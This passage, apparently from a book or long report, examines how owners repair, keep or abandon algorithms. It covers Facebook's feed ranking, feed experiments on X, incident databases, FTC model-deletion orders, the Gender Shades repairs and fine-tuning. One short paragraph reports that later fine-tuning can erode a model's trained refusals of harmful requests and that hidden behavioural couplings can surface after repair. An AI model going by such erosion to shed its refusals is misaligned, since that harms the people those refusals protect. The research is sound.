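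The change worked at first by Facebook's own figures, increasing interactions, daily users, revenue and time spent looking at feeds during 2018. But in April, Facebook found that it was reducing the number of daily Android app users in India, and by the end of September the company had chosen a mixture of social interactions and recommended video for 11 countries. Early the next year, the ranking team decided that the measure was no longer an effective way to increase visits.

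Other effects worried staff more. In November 2018 a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the pattern held for many of 13 other publishers and sites. The following April, colleagues reported complaints from political parties in Europe. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said they were trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning.

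The parties had an obvious interest in blaming Facebook for their own attacks, and the click figures show only a correlation. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes an outside study in which engagement with local Republican groups rose substantially after the change, although local Democratic groups posted more often. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the ranking either, but the complaints, the clicks and the study all suggest that the change had a political side effect.

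They also show why a feed is harder to repair than a photo app. Retraining a photo app's model doesn't change the shape of a steel urn in a picture, but a party's press office can write different posts when a feed's ranking changes. Each new set of weights changes what people find worth publishing, so the company ends up ranking different material from what it tested.

### Changing the weight of anger

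In 2017, Facebook began giving emoji reactions five times the weight of a like. By 2019, its data scientists had found that posts with "angry" reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*. A proposal that year to lower the weight of reactions failed at the last moment. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* quotes an employee who attributed this to caution about treating one emotion differently from another.

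In 2020 Facebook cut the "angry" reaction to 1.5 points, and in September it told employees that the value would fall to zero around the start of October. The planners had also considered 0.5, and they asked the communications department which number would be "more externally defendable", so the final choice was partly about public relations. The same set of changes excluded deleted comments and one-character comments.

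The libertarian magazine Reason (2021) objected that press coverage of the angry emoji was one-sided. "Love" had carried the same weight, and people clicked it 11 billion times a week, compared with 429 million for "angry", so "love" received the bonus about 26 times as often. This is a fair reply to the claim that Facebook set out to reward rage, but the figures don't show how the bonus affected political posts, where the mix of reactions may be very different from that on wedding photos.

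Even the "haha" reaction could be hard to value when ranking posts. An employee reported in 2019 that people in Myanmar took it as an insult on posts that weren't jokes.

Facebook also lowered the scores of individual posts it considered harmful, by 50% to 90%. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* points out that a post's score had no upper limit, so the penalty did little to the most popular posts. A post that scores 20 times as much as its neighbours still scores twice as much after a 90% cut. Live video had a similar advantage, with a weight up to 600 times that of other posts. Facebook capped the multiplier at 60 after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

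The size of a penalty is also a poor guide to its effect. In a simulation accompanying Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay, making people 10% less likely to see a post hardly changed how far it spread, but a 20% reduction cut its reach to about a tenth. People who don't see a post can't pass it on, and past some point the sharing dies out. Narayanan concludes in the essay that engineers have very little control over the effects of their ranking systems.

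"Very little" may be too strong, since Facebook could favour one kind of content over another. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) compared reactions to news posts with reactions to posts from restaurants, shops, sports leagues and streaming services, which should not have been affected by changes aimed at news. The study found that adjustments in those years made news less visible, and Facebook reversed course in 2025. But reducing the visibility of all news is a coarse adjustment, and Facebook repeatedly failed to reduce outrage without also reducing useful reporting.

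### Switching Facebook's ranking off

Facebook had tested removing the ranking. In February 2018, weeks after Facebook introduced the new measure, one of its researchers all but turned ranking off for 0.05% of users, or roughly a million people. Kantrowitz (2021), in *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment*, reported the result from leaked documents, and Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) quotes the main findings. Engagement dropped significantly. People hid 50% more posts and saw twice as many posts from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented there. They also spent longer scrolling in search of something interesting, so they saw more advertisements and brought in more revenue.

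Part of the damage came from how the researcher removed the ranking. Facebook normally held back posts from unfollowed pages because users complained about them, and the test removed that limit along with the predictions. A feed limited to accounts people followed would have kept those posts out. The hidden posts are also ambiguous evidence because, as one Techdirt reader argued, people can hide posts simply to tidy their feeds. Still, a 50% rise in hidden posts is hard to explain if people were just as happy with what they saw.

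A much better documented experiment took place around the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra, Jennifer Pan and other academics ran it with researchers at Meta and published the results in *Science* in 2023. They recruited around 40,000 volunteers through invitations on Facebook and Instagram, according to the news report *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023). For three months, some volunteers kept the usual feed and others saw the newest posts first. The researchers recorded what appeared in the feeds and how people used them, and surveyed people's political attitudes and knowledge.

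NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) summarises the findings. The volunteers with the usual feed spent 73% more time per day than the average monthly user in the United States, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. Dividing 1.37 by 1.73 gives 0.79, so chronological order reduced the time by about a fifth. It also changed what people saw:

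| Type of content | Average share of Facebook feed | Change on Facebook | Average share of Instagram feed | Change on Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

These are relative changes, so a rise of 68.8% takes a share of 2.6% to about 4.4%. On Facebook, people saw less abuse but more material from unreliable sources, moderate friends, and sources with politically mixed audiences. Removing ranking to clean up the feed would therefore have reduced one problem and worsened another.

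The chronological feed produced no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or the other main attitudes. Pan called it "no silver bullet". Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who organised the wider project, offered several possible reasons, including that three months was too short and that people also get information elsewhere.

The two experiments' results on time spent seem to conflict. In 2018 people spent longer scrolling, whereas in 2020 they spent less time on the platforms. The measures differ, and people may search harder at first and then visit less often. If so, the extra advertising revenue of 2018 would not have lasted.

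Neither experiment could show what would happen if Facebook removed ranking for everybody. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this point about the work of Guess and colleagues. When only a small group loses ranking, publishers and parties still write for the ranked majority, and the small group reads the same posts in a different order. The Polish party would have had no reason to become more positive for a few thousand volunteers. The paper's own comparison on Twitter found that posts chosen for engagement left readers feeling better about their political side and worse about the other, compared with posts in chronological order. But readers reported these feelings after each post, so the comparison doesn't show how long they last.

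### Switching X's ranking on and off

Most people in the 2020 experiment had already used a ranked feed for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested whether that history mattered. X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so the researchers could study people who had been using either one without needing the company's help.

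In the summer of 2023, researchers paid active users in the United States to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. Of these, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the ranked one. The table shows the effect of changing feeds compared with staying on the same one, in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary.

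| Outcome | Chronological to ranked | Ranked to chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Preference for conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

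In every row except the last, switching ranking on had a statistically significant effect and switching it off did not. The shifts were modest. For example, among people who started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who moved to the ranked feed considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed.

The study found no effect, although it was large enough to detect a full reversal. For the combined attitudes, the reported figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06 for the effect of switching off. A full reversal would have been about −0.12, far outside that range.

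The researchers compared two groups who had chosen different feeds beforehand, rather than switching ranking on and then off for the same people, so the word "reversal" needs some care. The chronological users were somewhat older, more often white and more likely to have a college degree. The results held after adjusting for such differences, but a trait like a preference for being in control could affect both the choice of feed and the response to a new one. The experiment shows that seven weeks without ranking did not shift the views of people accustomed to it. The researchers did not test whether people newly exposed to ranking would return to their old views once it was removed.

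The researchers have a plausible explanation for the difference. X's ranking showed users more conservative posts, more posts from political activists, and 58% fewer posts from news organisations. People who moved to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. The researchers found that these users' chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of users who had never switched. Turning ranking off changes the order of posts but not which accounts a user follows.

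This could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no political effect on Facebook and Instagram. But nobody has tested switching ranking on for users of those platforms, as was done on X, and X under Elon Musk may have been unusual in what it promoted.

### The choice under Article 38

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets users decide whether their recommendations are based on profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess things such as a person's interests or behaviour. Very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must offer at least one option without profiling for each system that recommends content. That option doesn't have to be the default, and it doesn't have to be chronological. A list of the most popular posts in Belgium, the same for everyone, would also qualify.

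Facebook users can click "Following" to see posts from the accounts they follow, newest first, as Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* explains. No one appears to have published a count of how many Europeans use this or any other option offered under Article 38. The closest figure comes from the X experiment, in which 24% of participants said they were already using the chronological feed. They were active American users of a site where the two feeds are adjacent tabs and many people come for the news, so the share on Facebook could easily be much lower.

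Even an exact count would be hard to interpret. Ranking is the default on X, and some of the other 76% may have preferred it while others may never have thought about it. Users of the chronological feed had to choose it, and they also used X more often than the rest.

### Why ranking stayed

Facebook had strong commercial reasons to keep ranking. It had designed the 2018 measure to stop a fall in engagement, and Meta has warned investors for years that its revenue could fall if users engage less. Meta's stock market value dropped by hundreds of billions of dollars when reports appeared in February 2022 that its number of active users had fallen for the first time. A lasting fall of a fifth in the time people spend on the feed might matter on that scale, though no single block of posts does.

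The February 2018 test rules out the crudest version of this explanation, that Facebook cared only about short-term advertising revenue. Switching ranking off brought in extra revenue, but Facebook kept it on, presumably because people who have to hunt for interesting posts will eventually stop coming. On that point, Facebook's interests and its users' largely coincide.

Users do seem to benefit from ranking. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe an internal presentation from May 2018 titled "Is Ranking Good?" The employee who wrote it answered "Probably", saying that people preferred ranked feeds and that use dropped immediately wherever Facebook disabled ranking. The employee also thought ranking had made people less selective about friends on the site. If the software hides dull posts, people have no reason to turn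 down another distant acquaintance, and they become less willing to share anything personal with the larger audience. Some colleagues disagreed.

Time on the site is weak evidence of benefit, though, since people can spend an hour on something they later regret. The X experiment included direct questions about well-being and found no significant effect from switching ranking on or off. The advantage to users looks more like convenience than happiness. That convenience matters to someone with 800 friends and ten minutes to read, but providing it doesn't require the particular weights Facebook chose, or even a prediction of engagement.

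Commercial dependence therefore explains more about how Facebook ranked posts than about why it ranked them at all. Twitter could stop cropping and show the whole photograph, but no feed can show 800 people's posts at once. Some rule has to put one of them first, and even a newest-first rule favours whoever posts most often. Facebook could have ranked posts by what people said was worth their time, and it experimented with this for political content. For the main feed, it kept returning to responses it could count within seconds and adjusted how many points each was worth.

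## How often algorithms are abandoned, and what remains afterwards

Facebook kept its feed ranking, but most of the other owners described so far gave up a feature, a project or a whole business. These cases do not show what owners usually do, because removals that embarrassed famous companies are easier to find than quiet repairs. Estimating how often removal happens requires cases that researchers collected by a stated method.

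### Forty campaigns against algorithms

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 algorithms that critics wanted their owners to abandon. They started with cases from research articles, read every incident posted before 2024 in three public databases of AI harms, asked activists and academics for more, and searched separately for cases outside the United States and Europe. They chose cases that covered many fields and had enough public records to reconstruct a timeline, and stopped when new cases no longer added new themes. The 40 include Twitter's image cropper, Amazon's recruiting software, benefit formulas, police software and facial recognition.

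Owners had abandoned 24 of the 40 algorithms by the time of the study, most of them by choice rather than because of a court order or a new law. Few explained why. The count is generous because it includes any product that at least one customer dropped, even if others kept using it.

The researchers divide the path to abandonment into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. For example, Pittsburgh began a predictive policing pilot with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in February 2017 without telling residents, who could discover it only when those researchers published a paper in October 2018. Students then diagnosed the problem by requesting public records, and found that nobody had properly consulted the neighbourhoods concerned. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, they disseminated their criticism through online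 teach-ins and a petition that gathered 3,600 signatures. The dialogue was short because the city replied that the pilot had already ended. In September the council decided to ban predictive policing permanently. In the last phase, death, a system's owner winds it down and the people it harmed seek redress. Other campaigns skipped phases or went back to earlier ones.

Organisations acted at very different speeds. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, shut down its chatbot Tessa two days after an activist posted screenshots of it giving advice that could trigger an eating disorder, such as counting calories. One of the charity's vice-presidents had at first accused her of lying. Jordan's government was still using an algorithm to choose which families receive cash assistance more than four years after launching it. Its one repair was to stop the algorithm from setting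 the amount each family received.

Johnson and colleagues trace such differences to seven factors. Consumer products were abandoned faster than government tools, because a chatbot's users know they are dealing with software and can stop using it, whereas a family under investigation by a welfare office may never learn that a program scored it. Stand-alone products were also easier to drop than algorithms that other systems depended on. When courts struck down formulas for allocating home care, officials had to train human assessors quickly. Publicity also sped up abandonment. Oregon had been piloting a tool for screening reports of child abuse for four years, and decided to drop it two weeks after an Associated Press story.

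Outside access mattered because critics need evidence. When Missouri published a proposed formula for home-care eligibility, legal aid groups and researchers asked nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients and found that many would lose care. The case also illustrates a fifth factor, early public notice, which sometimes led owners to drop an algorithm before it harmed anyone. The remaining two factors are a clearly stated purpose that critics can attack and lawmakers willing to act.

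Twitter's cropper had nearly everything that speeds abandonment. It was a consumer product, anyone could test it, the tests went viral, and little else depended on it. Facebook's feed is also a heavily criticised consumer product, but the company's revenue depends on it, and that dependence seems to have outweighed the publicity. The comparison can't show how much each factor matters in general, because publicity also helped determine which cases entered the study. Algorithms that nobody wrote about left too little of a record to include.

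### Why 24 out of 40 is not a rate

The same problem makes it wrong to conclude that owners abandon 60% of faulty algorithms. Every case in the study involved a campaign for abandonment or had already ended in abandonment. Johnson and colleagues present the 40 cases as a starting point for describing the process and do not claim that the sample is representative.

Suppose 1,000 algorithms develop a serious fault. Engineers quietly repair 900 of them. Critics campaign against 40 of the rest, and owners drop 24 of those 40. The abandonment rate is 60% among the algorithms that drew campaigns but 2.4% among all the faulty ones. Quiet removals also go uncounted. If owners had quietly dropped 100 of the 900 instead of repairing them, the overall rate would be 12.4%, and an outsider would see the same 40 cases.

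Databases of AI incidents come closer to a base rate of abandonment because they can include cases in which nobody demanded removal. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC repository, a public collection that volunteers compile mainly from news reports. The table shows some of the ten kinds of response the study looked for. One incident can appear in several rows.

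| Response | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51.0% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 121 | 11.4% |
| Change to the system's design | 112 | 10.6% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6.1% |
| Permanent or long-term end of a product, feature or dataset | 47 | 4.4% |

Ending the product or feature was the rarest response, and recorded design changes were more than twice as common. The exact count of 47 discontinuations may be wrong because a language model did the coding. The model agreed with human coders on 87% of actions in a test sample, but that average can't be used to estimate the error in such a small count. If the model had wrongly marked only 2% of the other incidents as discontinued, about 20 of the 47 would be mistakes.

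A later study, Chappidi and Singh's *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), used a different method and found almost the same share. In October 2025, they searched the repository, which then held 2,109 entries, for responses containing words such as "suspension", "scrapped" or "withdrawal". They read the 143 matches and excluded 52 because no AI system was involved, or because the owner had only updated the system or later restored it. The remaining 91 make up 4.3% of the entries. The agreement between the studies suggests that the counts are reliable, but any flaws in the repository affect both.

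These are shares of incidents, not of systems, so they can understate how often products are removed. An owner can remove a product only once, but a product that stays on sale can produce incidents for years. Suppose the owners of ten products remove five after a single incident each and keep the other five, which go on to cause nine incidents each. A database would contain 50 incidents and five removals, a rate of 10%, although half the products are gone. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found this kind of repetition in the AI Incident Database, where 41 of the 962 incidents they studied were Tesla crashes. In another 9.4% of incidents, nobody knew who had developed or deployed the system, usually because the incidents involved anonymous deepfakes, so no identifiable owner could have switched it off.

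The other difficulty is that companies rarely volunteer how they responded. Editors of that database have tried since 2023 to record the responses of developers and deployers, but they had tagged responses for only 48 incidents. Of the 163 reports they tagged, Richards and colleagues judged five to be official statements that an owner had volunteered. A blank entry may mean that the company did nothing, or that it fixed the fault without telling a journalist.

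A much larger collection has the opposite weakness. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, used a language model to extract responses from 9,705 news articles and found at least one response in 6,893 of them. Because they counted articles, a removal covered by fifty newspapers could count fifty times. Their classification of the responses is more informative. They started with a scheme that other researchers had built from 831 measures in 13 published frameworks for managing AI risk, but had to add a category for disabling or withdrawing a feature because the scheme had no separate one.

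None of these figures is a true base rate, but they all suggest that removal is not the default. When an AI system causes harm that reaches the news, the most common recorded response is a statement, and recorded repairs outnumber removals even though companies have little reason to publicise repairs. Removal looks common mainly in collections that researchers assembled by searching for removals.

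### Systems that governments cancelled

Government agencies might behave differently from firms, since they don't sell their algorithms and often face courts and auditors. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a report by the Data Justice Lab research group, identified 61 automated systems that agencies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. The researchers found them by asking experts in each country and searching news reports and official documents, mostly during 2020.

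In 18 of the 61 cases the authorities had banned a technology in advance, usually facial recognition, so there may have been no running system to remove. Agencies cancelled three of the others during development, nine after a trial and 31 after putting them to use. The researchers also recorded why, often giving several reasons for one system:

| Reason or influence | Systems |
|---|---|
| Agency's doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
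| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Official concern about privacy, fairness or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |

Doubts about whether a system works are the most common reason for abandoning it, well ahead of officials' own worries about fairness. Amazon's recruiting software fits this pattern, as it recommended unqualified people as well as penalising women. Chappidi and Singh likewise conclude that organisations often abandon AI for reasons other than ethics, including cost, poor data and changed priorities. Studies that define abandonment by harm, as Johnson and colleagues' does, will tend to miss systems that were dropped because they were not useful.

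The agencies also differ from a company like Twitter, which owned its model and could retrain it. Some agencies had built their own systems, but others had bought them or outsourced the work. An agency that rents software may be able to end the contract but not change the model. Cancellation is then evidence about the contract at least as much as about the technology.

Governments could take a long time to cancel a system even when it was plainly failing. Australia's "robodebt" system automatically matched records to identify people who had supposedly received too much in benefits, who then had to prove that they owed nothing. It ran for nearly four years despite official reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. Redden and colleagues can't say what share of government systems are cancelled, because most governments publish no register of the algorithms they use.

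### Epic's sepsis model, which the company overhauled

Epic, an American company that supplies hospitals with patient-record software, chose to repair its sepsis model extensively. The model, launched in 2017, alerts staff when a patient is at high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Several hundred US hospitals came to use it. From 2021, outside investigators found that the model was worse at distinguishing sepsis patients from others than the company had reported and raised many false alarms. According to Richards and colleagues, an Epic spokesperson responded that customers had been able to tailor the model to their own practice.

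Epic then rebuilt the model. Johnson and colleagues report that the second version used completely different inputs and was trained to predict a different outcome. Epic also recommended that each hospital train the model on its own patients' data instead of using it as supplied.

When a sepsis model moves to a hospital where sepsis is rarer, a larger share of its alarms can be false. Suppose it catches 80% of sepsis cases and raises a false alarm for 10% of other patients. In a hospital where 100 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, it gives 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so nearly half its alarms are right. In a hospital where only 20 in 1,000 do, it gives 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so about six out of seven are wrong and nurses may start to ignore them. Training on local data lets a hospital fit the model to its own patients.

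The overhaul repaired the feature, since hospitals kept their sepsis warnings, but it came close to removing the model. The new version had new inputs, a new target and locally fitted parameters, so little of the original can have survived. Studies that count removals would miss this case, just as they would miss Google's replacement of one image generator with another in Gemini. Epic's reasons are not on record, but the factors that Johnson and colleagues identify all favoured keeping the feature. The warnings were part of the record system that hospitals run on, and a hospital that lost them would still have needed some way to spot sepsis early. The rebuild does not show whether the second version raised fewer false alarms.

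### Past decisions

Switching an algorithm off stops new decisions but does not reverse old ones. In most of the cases Johnson and colleagues examined, owners who abandoned a system after using it did not reconsider its past decisions. As far as the researchers could establish, Oregon, for example, did not reopen the child welfare investigations it had closed while using its screening tool.

England's exam grades of 2020 are the best-known exception. The pandemic stopped students from sitting their A-levels, the exams that decide university places, so the authorities used an algorithm to standardise teachers' assessments, partly by reference to each school's past results. Students protested as soon as they saw their grades. About a week later the exam boards withdrew all the grades the algorithm had assigned, including those of students abroad, and issued new ones based on the teachers' assessments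 alone.

This reversal was unusually easy because the boards knew exactly whom the algorithm had graded and already had a substitute judgement for every student. The university places at stake were also still being filled. A firm that abandons a recruiting program, by contrast, may have no second opinion on the applicants it rejected, and other people now have the jobs.

When owners did correct past decisions, it was often because courts made them. A settlement in Idaho restored the original budgets of disabled people whose support a faulty formula had cut, but their lawyers had to spend 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care its algorithm had reduced. Hundreds of others in the same position received nothing, and the organisation that had developed the algorithm paid none of the settlement.

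In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration used a self-learning program from 2013 to 2019 to flag possible fraud, with dual nationality as one of its risk factors. Frimpong cites a parliamentary inquiry that found the authorities had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. In more than 1,600 cases, youth services took children from their homes as an indirect result. The government resigned in January 2021, well after the program had stopped.

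Johnson and colleagues write that the Dutch government paid €30,000 to every family that an algorithm had falsely accused, but Frimpong cites official reports from 2021 that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received payments. Johnson and colleagues may be describing what families were entitled to, or payments that came later. Either way, ending the program took far less time than compensating the people it had harmed.

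### Products and habits that outlast a removal

The software often survives too. PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will occur, grew out of a research project at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Los Angeles police used it for about nine years. A data leak later showed that its predictions disproportionately targeted Black, Latino and poor neighbourhoods. Los Angeles and Palo Alto dropped it, but public records showed that its maker still had contracts with dozens of other American cities, many of them previously undisclosed.

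After losing Los Angeles as a customer, the company behind PredPol renamed itself Geolitica and replaced its slogan, "The Predictive Policing Company", with one about data-driven community policing. In 2023 SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot-detection system ShotSpotter, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property and has since maintained versions of the prediction software. Johnson and colleagues count PredPol among the 24 abandoned algorithms in their study, which is accurate for Los Angeles, although the product itself continued.

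Less visible traces remain inside organisations. In 2022 Upol Ehsan and colleagues introduced the term "algorithmic imprint" for the effects an algorithm still has after its removal, through the infrastructure, working practices and social norms that formed around it. Even the corrected exam grades showed this imprint, because they were based on assessments that teachers had prepared as input for the algorithm.

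Frimpong describes several ways an algorithm can keep influencing decisions after it is abandoned. Staff may keep using its categories and thresholds as informal good practice. Its risk scores may stay in people's files, where later staff take them for facts and later models may learn from them. People who relied on the software for years may also have lost the skill or confidence to judge cases themselves. These mechanisms are plausible but hard to document. Frimpong concedes that no verified account shows how Amazon's recruiters worked after the company dropped its program, so any lasting influence there is an inference.

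### Orders to delete models

An owner who stops using a model can start again, unless a regulator has ordered the model's destruction or banned its use. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has done both.

The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had misled customers about its use of facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. A settlement finalized in 2021 required the company to delete those photos, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without customers' express consent, and any facial recognition models it had developed with customers' photos or videos. In 2022 the FTC settled with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over a weight-loss app that had collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. WW agreed to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from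 it and pay $1.5 million.

Neither order depended on showing that a model made mistakes. A facial recognition model trained on unlawfully used photographs may be very accurate, and that accuracy is part of what the company gained by breaking the law. Deleting only the photographs would let it keep that gain. Destroying the whole model also spares the regulator from checking whether the company has removed only what the model learned from the unlawful data, which is technically much harder.

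The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case against the drugstore chain Rite Aid concerned how a system behaved. Rite Aid had used facial recognition in more than 200 stores to alert employees to "persons of interest" who might commit crimes, and the FTC alleged that false matches had led staff to follow and accuse innocent customers. The December 2023 order banned the company from using facial recognition for security purposes for five years. It also required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and to adopt safeguards for any similar system in future.

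Rite Aid had already stopped using the technology in 2020, after an investigation by Reuters. The ban prevented the company from switching it back on, an option that owners normally keep when they remove a system voluntarily. The ban applied only to Rite Aid, so other retailers could go on using facial recognition.

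## How precisely learned behaviour can be repaired

If an owner wants to keep a feature running, engineers have to change one thing the model has learned and leave the rest undisturbed. Destroying the whole model, as the FTC's orders required, would remove the feature too.

### Why local changes spread

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues summed up their experience at Google as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The weight of each input in a learned system depends on the other inputs, so adding, altering or removing one can change the weights of all the others. In a résumé model, for example, a proxy such as "softball" can take over from a deleted word. The same principle applies to training settings and the choice of data.

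Changes to the model also affect other software that depends on it. Suppose a second team at the photo company can't retrain the model that confuses urns with cocktail shakers, so it adds a correction that subtracts 0.2 from the shaker score of anything made of steel. Later the first team fixes the model, and a real steel shaker now scores a correct 0.75. The correction lowers this to 0.55, below the 0.6 needed for a tag, so improving the model has made the app worse. Sculley and colleagues warn that a chain of such corrections can reach a deadlock, where improving any one part harms the whole system. Some programs also use a model's scores without its owners' knowledge, so the owners won't know to test those programs after a change.

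The behaviours of a neural network share parts. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* explains that an AI model's neurons, its small units of calculation, do not each correspond to one concept. The network spreads information across them in overlapping patterns, which researchers call superposition. If the same neurons help represent urns, thermos flasks and brass bells, changing how the model handles urns also affects how it handles flasks and bells. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) argues that this sharing makes side effects hard to predict, and that these often go unnoticed until something fails.

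Cammarata disputes this account in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the research company Goodfire, and argues that the field misread its early evidence. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames most such puzzles on flaws in the model's design and weak research tools, and reports that after ordinary design improvements, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. The essay calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, changes would still spread to other behaviours, because a neuron that detects polished metal lids would help the model recognise both urns and shakers. But engineers could see beforehand which behaviours depended on that neuron.

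### The face-analysis repairs of 2018

One of the best-documented repairs of a learned system was made despite the system's shared parts. Gender Shades, a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial software that classifies photographed faces as male or female. The software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In December 2017, the researchers sent the results to IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++. They published the results with the companies' names the following February.

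Raji and Buolamwini (2019, *Actionable Auditing*) repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The table gives the difference in each product's error rate between the group it served worst and the group it served best.

| Product | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 | Days from notice to new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points | 66 |
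| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points | 189 |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points | 190 |

The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. No other group's error rate rose, and the overall rate fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

The repair had a clear target because the software had only two possible answers and the researchers had labelled every face with one of them. Their collection of portraits of members of parliament was also a suitable test set, with 44.6% women and 46.4% darker-skinned people. Other widely used collections had as few as 5.4% darker-skinned faces, so a company testing on them could easily miss the problem. The companies had a commercial reason to act, because the study ranked them against their rivals. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, still misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women in August 2018. Nobody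 had measured these two companies' earlier performance, so the comparison can't prove that publicity caused the named companies' improvement.

The companies' statements suggest that they relied mainly on more varied training data. They replaced whole versions of their products and could let other answers change as long as the scores improved, which is easier than changing one behaviour in isolation. Their original error was also common enough to show up in a modest number of portraits, whereas Google, by the rule of three, would have needed millions of photographs without a gorilla error to show that the error was rare enough.

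How complete the repair looks depends on the test. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, counting only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. Progress on this task also did not carry over to all face software. A 2019 US government study examined 189 programs that check whether two photographs show the same person, and found false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the program.

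### Further training on corrected examples

The makers of a large language model rarely retrain it from the beginning to fix one fault, because the computation costs too much. They usually fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a small, specially chosen set of examples:

1. Engineers collect requests that the model handles badly and write the answers they want.
2. They start from the existing parameters and adjust them in small steps until the model gives answers like these.
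3. To save computation, they often freeze the original parameters and train a small add-on. With the common method LoRA, a layer that used to multiply its input by a table of numbers W now multiplies it by W + BA, where B and A are two much thinner tables.
4. They test the model on new requests of the same kind, and ideally on unrelated ones.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 32, B and A together contain about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. But the layer uses W + BA for every request, so changing only these numbers can still affect many behaviours.

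*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how easily a test can miss the damage done by a repair. The study compared two models' answers with those of different groups of people, described by country, age and other traits. It then fine-tuned each model on the five groups that model represented worst, and checked the other 58 for side effects. On average, neither model showed a statistically significant one. The results by country were less reassuring for the Polish model Bielik, whose five worst-represented groups were all American before the repair and all elderly Chinese people afterwards.

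An average can hide such a shift because it spreads the harm over all the groups. If five of the 58 groups get worse by 0.2 on some scale and the other 53 stay the same, the average worsens by only 0.017. To find the damage, engineers have to look at each group separately, and they can only do this for groups they have thought of.

Corrections made this way can also wear off. Developers train models further to refuse harmful requests, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that later fine-tuning for other purposes can make them less likely to refuse. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes how training on documents can link two behaviours inside a model without noticeably changing either. The link shows only when someone later fine-tunes one behaviour and the other changes too, so a repair can bring out a behaviour that no earlier test had detected.

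### Editing a stored fact

Model editing aims at a smaller target, such as a single wrong fact. Suppose a language model tells visitors that a museum closes on Mondays, when it closes on Tuesdays. One family of methods treats a layer of the network as a lookup table. The model turns the museum's name into a list of numbers, k, and the layer returns Wk, which leads to the answer "Monday". An engineer then proceeds as follows:

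1. Find a layer that contributes strongly to the wrong answer.
2. Calculate the output v that would lead to "Tuesday".
3. Make the smallest change to W that produces v when the input is k.

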